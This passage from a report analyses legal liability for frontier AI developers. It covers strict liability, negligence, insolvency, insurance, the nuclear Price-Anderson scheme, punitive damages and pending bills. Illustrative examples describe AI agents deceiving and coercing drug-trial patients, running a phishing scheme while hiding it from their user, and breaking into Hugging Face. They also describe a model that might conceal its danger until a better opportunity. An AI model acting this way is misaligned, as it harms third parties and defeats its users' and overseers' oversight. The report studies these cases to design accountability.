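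In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court took a similar view of companies that had made valves and pumps for warships. Other companies' parts, used with that equipment, had exposed a sailor to asbestos. The court refused to hold the valve and pump makers liable, doubting that a manufacturer could insure against every product someone might use with its own. Ramakrishnan thinks this concern is greater for general-purpose models, which people can adapt in far more ways.

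A contract can reduce the difficulty when the developer knows who will modify its model. A developer strictly liable to outsiders could still require the university to test its modified version and reimburse the developer for any damages resulting from the changes. The university would then have a reason to be careful, provided it had enough money to pay. But a developer has no contract with a thief, and it cannot rely on one with an anonymous person who downloads a model and removes its safeguards.

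### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights is likely to create large external benefits because the developer gives away something that others value. Ramakrishnan notes that researchers outside the big companies can then study the model's internal workings, which they generally cannot do by querying it online. Open weights may also make the industry less concentrated and encourage other countries to build on American models. However, they could also strengthen the military and intelligence services of hostile governments.

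A developer loses control of a model's weights once they are public, so its most important precaution is deciding whether to publish them. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if it published a model and a terrorist group used a modified version to build a biological weapon.

The comparison with logged access showed that strict liability can encourage a harmful open release if victims can trace little of the damage. It can also prevent a useful release. Suppose that publishing a model's weights earns the developer $3 million, brings other people $20 million in benefits and causes $5 million of harm. If victims can trace all of the harm, the developer will not publish, and society will lose a net benefit of $18 million.

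A developer can keep some of the benefits of openness without publishing everything at once. It can give trusted researchers the full weights while the public uses the model over the internet, or it can release smaller versions first. OpenAI released a language model in stages in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and holding back larger ones over concerns about misuse. Strict liability would encourage these compromises where they reduce traceable harm, but they would still leave out many independent researchers and small companies.

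### Small developers

Strict liability could also favour large developers over small ones, especially if insurers cannot judge the risk. Suppose an insurer charges $5 million a year to cover a model whose true expected harm is $1 million a year. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can pay. A start-up that earns $4 million a year from its model has to close, even though the model is worth more than its expected harm. If the true expected harm were $5 million, the start-up ought to close unless its model brought other people more than $1 million a year in benefits.

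Small developers should not be exempt because of their size alone, since the danger comes from what a model can do. A three-person company that downloads a powerful model and removes its safeguards may create more risk than a large company that keeps them in place. A rule that applied strict liability only to models with capabilities on a short list of dangerous ones would leave most small developers under negligence for now, because they do not build such models. It would still affect them indirectly if their model suppliers responded by restricting what customers could change.

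## When the harm exceeds what the developer can pay

A catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, and the victims would then bear part of the loss even if they won in court. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that being judgment-proof weakens the incentive to take care under both strict liability and negligence, but not equally.

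Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000, because they lose everything either way. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and may then spend too little on its safety.

A company with limited assets may be more careful under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, care only makes an accident less likely, so it slightly improves the company's chance of keeping its assets. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if an accident happens, so care protects everything the company has. This advantage does not extend to how much of the activity the company does, because under negligence a careful company pays nothing for the risk that remains, however rich it is.

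### Three safety regimes

Ramakrishnan uses this point to argue against strict liability for AI. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $200 billion in damage. It can choose a basic, an advanced or a comprehensive safety regime. The first three columns below give Ramakrishnan's figures, and the other two follow from them.

| Safety regime | Cost ($ million) | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm ($ million) | Developer's expected cost under strict liability ($ million) |
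|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society. It costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm, so the Hand formula requires it. But a strictly liable developer can lose no more than the $5 billion it has, so only the last column matters to it. It chooses the basic regime, which costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of losing everything, for a total expected cost of $60 million.

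Under negligence, the developer's choice depends on what courts require. If they require the advanced regime, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than $60 million. If they require the comprehensive regime, it would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it chooses the basic regime and accepts that a court will find it negligent if the catastrophe happens.

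Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive regimes. With these figures, it gives a significant incentive to adopt only the advanced regime. A developer using the basic regime expects to pay $50 million in damages, so spending another $190 million on the most expensive regime is not worthwhile, even if doing so removes all liability.

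A richer developer has more to lose, so it takes more care under either rule.

| Developer's assets | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require the advanced regime | Negligence, if courts require the comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| $5 billion | Basic | Advanced | Basic |
| $20 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |
| $35 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Comprehensive |
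| $50 billion | Comprehensive | Advanced | Comprehensive |

Under negligence, the developer adopts the comprehensive regime once its assets reach $30 billion, if courts require that regime. Under strict liability, it does so once its assets reach $37.5 billion. Negligence therefore leads to more care only within certain ranges of wealth, and only if courts set a suitable standard. If courts require only the advanced regime, perhaps because nobody can prove that the comprehensive one was practical, a developer with $50 billion takes more care under strict liability than under negligence.

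In the $5 billion row, the developer takes more care when courts require less. In *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability*, Ganuza and Gomez (2004) prove that this can happen whenever an injurer has limited assets. They recommend that courts require the ideal level of care or the highest level the injurer would choose to meet, whichever is lower. In one of their examples, negligence achieves the ideal level of care if the injurer's assets cover at least 37% of the harm, whereas strict liability achieves it only if the assets cover all of the harm.

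The recommendation would be awkward to apply to AI. A start-up and a large company might release equally dangerous models, and the court would have to hold the start-up to a lower standard because it had less to lose. A single standard for the industry would be either too strict for some developers to bother meeting or too lax for the rest.

Other economists doubt that negligence always does better when injurers cannot pay. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can lead to more care if care costs money rather than effort. One reason is that victims cannot collect money a company has spent on safety. But this makes little difference when accidents are rare. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer that spends $200 million on the comprehensive regime has that much less to lose in bankruptcy, but at a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the expected saving is only $200,000. Dari-Mattiacci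 and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, also consider victims who are reluctant to sue, and conclude that negligence may be better than strict liability, worse, or no different.

### What developers have to lose

The largest frontier developers are worth far more than $37.5 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in October 2025, when Alphabet, Google's parent company, had a market value of more than $3 trillion. Ramakrishnan cites a report that big American technology companies would spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026. With the example's figures, companies this large would choose the comprehensive regime under strict liability, and also under negligence if courts required that regime.

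A company's market value is a better measure of what its owners could lose than of what victims could collect. Much of an AI company's value comes from the future profits investors expect, and those expectations might collapse after a catastrophe. A company can also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little.

Even the richest developers would be judgment-proof in a large enough disaster. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has adopted the comprehensive regime, which leaves a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe, but the harm would be $10 trillion instead of $200 billion. Another $1 billion of precautions would halve the chance and prevent $5 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, those precautions would save the developer only $250 million in expected damages, so it would not take them. It would not take them under negligence either, because spending the extra $1 billion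 to escape liability would save it only $500 million in expected damages.

Strict liability is weakest when a precaution makes a disaster smaller but no less likely. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the more profitable release would do $5 trillion of damage and the safer one $1 trillion. A strictly liable developer would go bankrupt in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, a developer that chose the safer release might persuade a jury that it had been careful, and so avoid bankruptcy.

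Ramakrishnan adds that a negligence rule gives a company's lawyers and compliance staff more influence, because they can tell managers that following best practice may save the company from bankruptcy. They cannot say this under strict liability. Ramakrishnan's argument depends on courts recognising good practice. If developers doubt that courts will, they may decide that expensive precautions will not protect them.

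A court might also reduce the damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair or bad for society. A developer that expects this will take less care, even if it could pay in full.

### How insurance can bring the cost forward

If the law required developers to insure against the harm they might cause, they would pay for the risk before anything went wrong. Suppose the developer with $5 billion must buy cover for the full $200 billion, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The premium would be $2 billion with the basic regime, $1 billion with the advanced one and $200 million with the comprehensive one. Adding the cost of safety brings the total for the comprehensive regime to $400 million, the lowest of the three, so the developer would choose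 it. It would go ahead only if the release was worth at least that much.

Few developers would buy this much cover voluntarily. As Shavell explains, if someone with $30,000 in assets insures against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne.

Compulsory insurance works better with strict liability than with negligence, because under strict liability the premium includes the risk that remains even when a developer takes due care. Under negligence, an insurer would charge nothing to a developer that was certain to meet the standard of care. So although insolvency weakens the case for strict liability, insurance can restore much of it if insurers can price the risk correctly.

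To do that, insurers need to know how careful the developer is. Shavell expects them to find this out when they can cheaply check for a safety device, but not when they have to judge how well a company trains its staff. Suppose the insurer cannot tell which safety regime the developer uses, so it assumes the worst and charges $4 billion. The developer then gains nothing from spending on safety. If it still goes ahead with the release, it will drop even the basic regime, and the chance of a catastrophe will rise from 1% to 2%. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise concludes that compulsory insurance tends to reduce risk if insurers can observe care, and otherwise weakens the incentive to take it.

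An insurer could check whether a developer had run a particular test or kept its model weights on secure computers, but it would find it harder to check whether staff had read the test transcripts carefully. It would also need to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about that chance. One partial answer is to make the developer pay the first few billion dollars of any claim itself, so that it still has a financial reason to be careful.

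Insurance can change a developer's behaviour without covering the whole loss. In Ramakrishnan's example, a $32.5 billion policy, added to the developer's own $5 billion, would make the comprehensive regime worth choosing, again if the insurer could observe care. But even a policy of that size may be hard to buy. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 interview, Weil said that the largest policies tend to be around $10 billion, which would pay for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. Together with the developer's assets, a $10 billion policy would lead the developer to choose the advanced regime.

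Insurers have been wary of much smaller AI claims. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. A month later it reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer business policies that excluded AI liabilities. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

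Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy the insurance nor raise enough capital from investors to replace it would not be allowed to deploy the model. This is partly to give a more cautious company a say in the decision. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, explains why this could matter in a race. If developers disagree about the danger, the ones that most underestimate it will invest the most and are likely to lead the industry. An insurer that made the same mistake would lose money, so insurers usually charge extra when a risk is uncertain.

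A legislature could instead let only companies with large assets develop frontier models. Shavell objects that this excludes companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. For example, a chemical plant might have a small chance of causing several million dollars of damage, but an expected harm of only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million in assets would exclude smaller firms that would be willing to pay $100,000 to operate.

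Courts or legislatures could also make a developer's parent company, investors or lenders liable. This works best if the party made liable can control what the developer does. Research that Ganuza and Gomez review suggests that making lenders liable can give borrowers less reason to prevent an accident, because lenders charge more for their loans and the borrower then keeps less of its profit when nothing goes wrong.

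### The nuclear precedent

Commercial nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s. Companies were reluctant to build reactors because an accident might bankrupt them, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the Act encouraged private investment by capping each plant owner's liability.

Money for the victims of an accident comes from two layers.

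| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, in equal shares | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls the pool a system of self-insurance. Owners pay into it only after an accident whose damage exceeds the private insurance. If an accident caused $5 billion in damage, the insurer would pay $500 million and the owners would pay about $47 million for each reactor.

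If the damage exceeded both layers, each owner could owe up to another 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains. That brings the total to a little over $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. Victims of a $200 billion accident would have a legal claim to about 8% of their losses.

Trout would adapt this system to AI. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for what Trout calls critical AI occurrences, meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance. It would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else, such as the company that deployed the model.

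Trout argues that insurers would act partly as regulators. Insurers usually have little reason to pay for safety research, because their competitors would benefit too. But no single insurer could bear a catastrophic AI risk, so Trout expects insurers to pool their money and stop competing. The pool would gain from any research, inspection or advice that reduced its losses. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides nuclear liability cover, already sends specialist engineers to inspect plants.

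The nuclear companies also monitor one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspecting plants and sharing good practices. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them on to the company's board and the official regulator, and helped get the company's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed. The companies have a financial reason to care about their competitors' safety, since they would all pay for a serious accident at any plant.

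Frontier developers might watch one another in the same way if they shared the cost of a catastrophe. Lawfare has published a proposal for shared liability among frontier AI companies. But five developers would each have to pay $3 billion to match the nuclear pool, or $40 billion to cover $200 billion in harm. The money would be hardest to collect if the disaster also damaged the wider economy or led governments to shut down the industry.

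A pool also gives a careless company little reason to improve. After a nuclear accident, the owner of the damaged plant pays the same amount per reactor into the pool as everyone else. So Price-Anderson may be better at raising money for victims than at making each company pay for the danger it creates. Weil makes a similar criticism, and argues that nuclear regulators at least know how to make a power plant safe, whereas no regulator could write rules that would make an AI system safe regardless of its capabilities.

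Weil is especially critical of the cap because it leaves the public to bear the largest losses. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap well above its assets, backed by insurance, makes it pay more than it otherwise would. Trout also expects that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would only reduce how much developers do, without making them more careful.

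Supporters of strict liability see reducing a dangerous activity as one of the rule's main benefits, so for them Trout's last point does not count against a higher cap. A $200 billion cap would be far below the value of the largest companies. Through insurance, it would increase what a start-up had at stake, but it would protect Alphabet from damages above the cap that the company could afford to pay.

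### Charging for catastrophes that did not happen

Weil proposes instead to make developers pay after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A court would add punitive damages to the victims' compensation, based on the expected cost of the catastrophe that the developer had risked. These damages would charge the developer for a risk that the law could never make it pay for after a catastrophe, rather than punish wicked behaviour.

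Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. To make the developer pay that much on average, a court has to consider how likely the smaller accident was. If the accident had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the award should be $10 billion, because one-tenth of $10 billion is $1 billion. If it had a 1 in 100 chance, the award should be $100 billion.

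In Weil's example, an AI system recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug by deceiving and coercing them. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury decides that using the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $2 billion, so each patient receives another $20 million. These awards are large enough only if the developer was certain to face such a lawsuit. With a 10% chance of one, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm.

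A formula that Weil (2024) gives in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* can correct this. One plaintiff's punitive damages are

N × (Cp / Ct) × (Ep / Ea).

N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate. Cp is the plaintiff's own compensation, and Ct is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. If a smaller accident was unlikely, Ct is small and the award rises. The last fraction compares Ep, how much preventing this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, with Ea, the average reduction across all the injuries the system might cause. If a chatbot gives someone bad cooking advice, fixing the problem will do little to prevent a pandemic, so the award should be small.

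Developers might try to avoid these awards by preventing the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For instance, they could train a model not to deceive people in drug trials, but it might still deceive them when the stakes were higher. The formula is meant to remove this incentive by making the award larger when the accident is rarer. But that works only if the developer can pay the larger award, as the following figures show for the 1 in 10,000 risk.

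| Chance of the smaller accident | Award | Expected payment if the developer can pay in full | Expected payment if the developer has $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $50 million |

A developer with $50 billion saves $950 million in expected damages by making the accident a hundred times rarer, even if the risk of catastrophe stays the same. Weil acknowledges that developers could game the scheme in this way, and wants courts to give the most weight to accidents whose prevention would also prevent catastrophes. Weil also accepts that the scheme would not work well if developers expected few such accidents before a catastrophe. The agents' breach of Hugging Face in 2026 shows that some failures are discovered while the damage is small, but a model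 that waited for a better opportunity might give no warning.

Existing law is a further obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only when a defendant acted maliciously or recklessly, but a developer can be strictly liable even if it was careful. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In the drug trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation.

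In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil writes that no precedent bases punitive damages on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court came close in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), when it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded. But the defendant had acted in bad faith, so the case offers little support for punishing a careful company.

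Weil does not expect courts to make these changes on their own. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability, but courts have not adopted the idea. A state legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness. Doing so by statute would give developers fair warning, which might answer part of the constitutional objection. The legislature could also direct some of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, as Weil suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so that a few plaintiffs would not receive all the money.

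Juries would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and an expert who said 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 would increase the award tenfold. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because developers respond to the award they expect. Weil also argues that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. That is a fair reply to people who would rather rely on regulators. But juries may not be right on average, since jurors who have just heard how a system deceived a hundred patients may overestimate the chance that it would have done something far worse.

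### Whether liability should lead or fill gaps

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should fill gaps until legislators pass proper safety regulation, and then support that regulation. Besides the problem of insolvency, they point out that a claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that most cases settle without creating precedent. A regulator can require a precaution before anyone gets hurt, even from a company that could never pay for the harm.

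Weil argues for relying mainly on liability, because a regulator can only require precautions it knows about, while strict liability gives developers a reason to find new ones. Regulation can also leave companies doing too much of a risky activity, as Shavell notes, because a company that follows the safety rules does not pay for the harm it still causes.

Weil would allow some regulation alongside liability, as long as following the rules did not protect a developer from lawsuits. For example, Weil concedes that AI companies may be unable to defend their models against hackers working for a foreign government, and suggests security rules and direct government help.

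In September 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, and that governments should build on tort law instead. By 2026, Ramakrishnan had concluded that such capabilities were emerging, and said regulation before release was urgently needed.

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can make a developer more reckless after an accident. A company that expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit has little left to protect, so it may gamble on a risky new model that could earn enough to save it. A negligence rule may reduce this temptation, because the company might still win the lawsuit and further recklessness could turn the jury against it. A government bailout might not remove the temptation, since the company's managers could still lose their jobs and fortunes. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators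 consider making managers personally liable in some cases, for instance if their company caused a catastrophe without having hired independent experts to look for the risk. Fear of losing their own money might make managers more careful, but their combined fortunes would cover very little of a $200 billion loss.

Weil's insurance requirement narrows the gap between the two sides, because it would also block some releases before any harm occurred. Weil calls it a hybrid of liability and regulation. In the AXRP interview, Weil suggests that a regulator could estimate the worst harm a model might do and require that much insurance, leaving the insurer to decide whether the model was safe enough to cover. If the regulator set the amount too low, the developer could still cause more harm than it could pay for. If no insurer would cover the required amount, the rule would in effect ban the model,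 unless the developer's investors could put up the money themselves.

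## What proposed laws would do

Several proposed laws would change who pays for harm from AI, but only some would impose strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures. Rhode Island's 2025 bill, SB 358, is narrower. Members of Congress have proposed the CLAIM Act, the AI LEAD Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act, and the European Union has a new Product Liability Directive.

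| Proposal | Who pays | Who can claim | Harm covered | What the victim must prove, besides harm and causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | Anyone, including users | Catastrophes | Nothing more |
| SB 358 | The developer, if users and intermediaries are innocent | Innocent third parties | Wrongs by AI systems | Conduct that would be a tort if a human did it |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | People harmed by AI agents | Harm by AI agents | No need to prove lack of reasonable care |
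| AI LEAD Act | Developers, sometimes deployers | Individuals and attorneys general | Harm from AI products | A defect, a missing warning or a broken warranty |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Victims and prosecutors | Hacking | Fault |
| EU directive | Manufacturers | Individuals, including bystanders | Injury and damage to private property | A defect |

In October 2026 the three federal proposals were still bills or discussion drafts. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

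### The ARCH Act

The ARCH Act would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, so victims would not have to persuade a court to classify it that way. They would have to prove that a frontier model caused a catastrophic harm, but not that anyone was careless or that the model was defective. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own or contrary to its design.

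The bill applies to companies that control a model capable of causing a catastrophe and have done a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that each state could change. A parent company that manages the work day to day would also be liable, so a developer could not protect itself by moving its riskiest research into a subsidiary with few assets. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full damages from any of them, and that developer could then recover a share from the others.

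The Act would exempt cloud providers, universities, ordinary users and businesses that deploy a model, though existing law would still apply to them. It would also exempt a three-person company that downloads a powerful model and removes its safeguards, because the company has never trained a model on that scale. The company's victims could sue it for negligence, or sue the original developer under the Act.

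Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) makes the residual-risk part of the case for strict liability but does not mention consent. It compares frontier AI to blasting because the risk stays high "even with safeguards in place". It also argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies control the evidence, and that the public cannot trust these companies to take reasonable care. This lack of trust supports tougher enforcement of negligence law as much as it supports strict liability.

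The bill lets anyone who suffers catastrophic harm sue, whether or not they used the model. It has no equivalent of the Restatement's exception for people who seek a benefit from a dangerous activity. This omission would hardly matter in a pandemic, since almost none of the victims would have caught the disease by using the model. It matters more for smaller harms, because of how the bill counts them.

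### The hundredth death

Under the ARCH Act, a harm is catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Significant disruption of critical infrastructure also qualifies, with no minimum number of victims or amount of damage.

The bill adds up all the deaths that one developer's models cause over any 12 months, even if they come from separate events. A developer with 500 million users would reach the threshold if its models caused one death a year for every five million users. A hundred unrelated deaths, some from bad medical advice and others from suicides that a chatbot encouraged, would count as a catastrophe. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes was meant to leave such cases to negligence law.

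The threshold also weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose that damages are $10 million per death and that a careful developer's models cause 60 separate deaths a year. A new precaution that no plaintiff could have identified would cost $50 million and prevent 20 of those deaths, or $200 million of harm. If the developer were strictly liable for every death, it would save $150 million by taking the precaution. Under the ARCH Act it would save nothing, because neither 60 deaths nor 40 would reach the threshold.

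Just above the threshold, the incentive to prevent deaths is too strong. A developer whose models cause 110 deaths a year would owe $1.1 billion. It would owe nothing if it cut the number to 95, so it would be willing to spend up to $1.1 billion to prevent $150 million of harm. It might do so by withdrawing a health chatbot that saved more people than it harmed. The families of people who died in January would also have no claim under the Act until the hundredth person died, perhaps in December, and the developer would have a strong incentive to dispute the hundredth death.

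If the bill counted deaths from each event separately, this cutoff would cause fewer problems, because few engineered pandemics would kill about 100 people. But a faulty model that killed two patients in each of 80 hospitals might then fall below the cutoff. Legislators could avoid both problems by adding together only deaths with a common cause, such as the same flaw in a model.

The infrastructure clause has no threshold at which liability abruptly begins, but it is unclear which losses it covers. If an AI agent shut down a city's power grid, the grid's owner could presumably recover repair costs. The bill does not specify whether a restaurant could recover a week's lost revenue, a kind of loss that courts have usually been reluctant to compensate.

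The Act also has no version of Weil's punitive damages for catastrophes that did not happen, so existing law would still govern small accidents that could have been disasters.

### Open weights, reimbursement and insurance

A developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model, or one derived from it, caused within five years. The general rule for other frontier models has no such time limit. If courts treated the five years as a limit on that rule, a developer's liability would end if it published the weights but not if it kept the model on its own computers. Yet other people can keep using published weights indefinitely, whereas a developer can switch off a model it hosts. The best reason for the cut-off is that a five-year-old model may add little to what newer ones can do, though that depends on how fast defences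 improve.

The ban on waivers would prevent terms of service from requiring arbitration of claims under the Act or limiting the damages, so Ball's plan to settle liability by contract could not apply to these harms.

The Act would also bar frontier developers from making their business customers reimburse them. The institute wants to stop large developers from pushing liability onto small companies that have little ability to test or fix a model. But reimbursement can be useful when the customer could have prevented the harm. If a hospital chain carelessly retrained a model and caused 100 deaths, the original developer would pay and could not recover the money from the chain by contract. The families could still sue the chain for negligence, which would give it some reason to be careful.

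A more serious problem is that the ban, as worded, could also void liability insurance. It voids any contract under which someone other than a frontier developer must "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer for liability under the Act. Liability insurers promise to do this, and the bill makes no exception for insurance. A court would probably conclude that legislators had commercial contracts in mind, but an insurer might not want to rely on that.

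The Act also would not require any insurance. The institute itself warns that a single failure could do more harm than any insurer could cover. The developer might be unable to pay for it either, and unlike the nuclear industry's scheme, the Act has no fund to compensate victims.

### Rhode Island and the careful human

SB 358, which Weil helped to design, follows the argument from nonconsent more closely. Weil illustrates it with a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. The user has done nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name any precaution the developer should have taken, so possibly nobody would be liable under existing law.

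Under SB 358, the victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay, however careful it had been.

Some torts require a particular state of mind. Fraud, for example, requires an intention to deceive, and many people doubt that an AI system can intend anything. The bill would let a court presume that the system had whatever state of mind the court would infer from the same behaviour in a human. The developer could try to rebut the presumption.

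The comparison with a human also limits what the developer must pay for. Suppose an AI system is driving a van and hits a child who runs out from behind a parked car. If a careful human driver could not have stopped in time, a human who hit the child would have committed no tort, so the developer would owe nothing. If a careful driver would have seen the child in time to stop but the system did not, the developer would owe damages even if it had used the best training methods available.

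SB 358 would therefore make even a careful developer liable, but only when its system behaved worse than a careful person would. This resembles vicarious liability, with the AI system in the place of the employee. The developer would bear only part of the risk that remains after it has taken care. If a developer could easily make a system ten times safer than a human driver, the bill would give it little reason to do so.

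Courts would also struggle to apply this test to tasks that no human performs. Driving has a familiar standard of care, but nobody knows how a careful person would rebalance a power grid 10,000 times a second. The test works better for hacking, theft and fraud, because these are wrong no matter how quickly they are done.

Unlike the ARCH Act, SB 358 leaves a large gap for harm that a user intended. If a terrorist used a model to design a pathogen, the developer would not be liable under the bill's rule, and the victims would have to prove negligence. The bill is best suited to AI systems that go wrong by themselves, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But it has no hundredth-death problem, since each phishing victim in Weil's example could sue over a stolen identity.

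The bill did not become law in 2025. Weil hopes other states will pass similar bills, though he also sees a case for federal liability rules, which Congress could combine with requirements for insurance, safety testing and disclosure.

### Strict liability, defects and fault in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the federal proposal closest to the argument on October 7, 2026. Targeted News Service describes the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft, an early version that legislators publish for comment. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, explains that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable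 care. The draft thus addresses both harm to nonusers and payment for residual risk. It focuses on harm by AI agents, so it fits the break-ins of 2026 better than it fits a chatbot that answers a terrorist's questions.

The AI LEAD Act is older and less relevant to the argument about risks imposed without consent. Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, in September 2025. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), went to the Judiciary Committee. It would classify AI systems as products. In the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, which is a case for protecting customers and their families rather than strangers.

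Developers would be liable for defective designs, missing warnings, broken promises about the product, and unreasonably dangerous defects. A plaintiff could challenge a design by showing that a reasonable alternative existed. If nobody knows how to build a safer model, that may be as hard as proving negligence. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that a plaintiff could instead show that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill does not expressly define. A court might apply it to a model whose dangers plainly outweighed its uses, but is unlikely to apply it to a valuable model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe.

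The AI LEAD Act might go further than ordinary products liability in one respect. The Senate Judiciary Committee defines a developer to include anyone who designs or produces an AI system for their own commercial use. That could cover a model that a company uses internally and never sells, though victims would still have to prove one of the bill's grounds for liability.

Under the federal bill described in Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a business deploying an AI system could be liable if it misused the system or modified it without permission. The business could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and able to pay, so victims could still pursue the business if the developer was bankrupt. The bill would also apply to lawsuits over harm that happened before it passed. That might compensate past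 victims, but it cannot change what precautions people took before the harm.

The bipartisan push in the Senate in late September 2026 focused on hacking. Stanciuc reports that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts by itself. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, therefore proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend that law. Hawley announced the bill on September 29, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported its introduction two days later.

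Under the bill's fault-based standard, a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Frontier developers already test their models for this ability, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. As under negligence, people harmed by a careful developer's agent would get no compensation.

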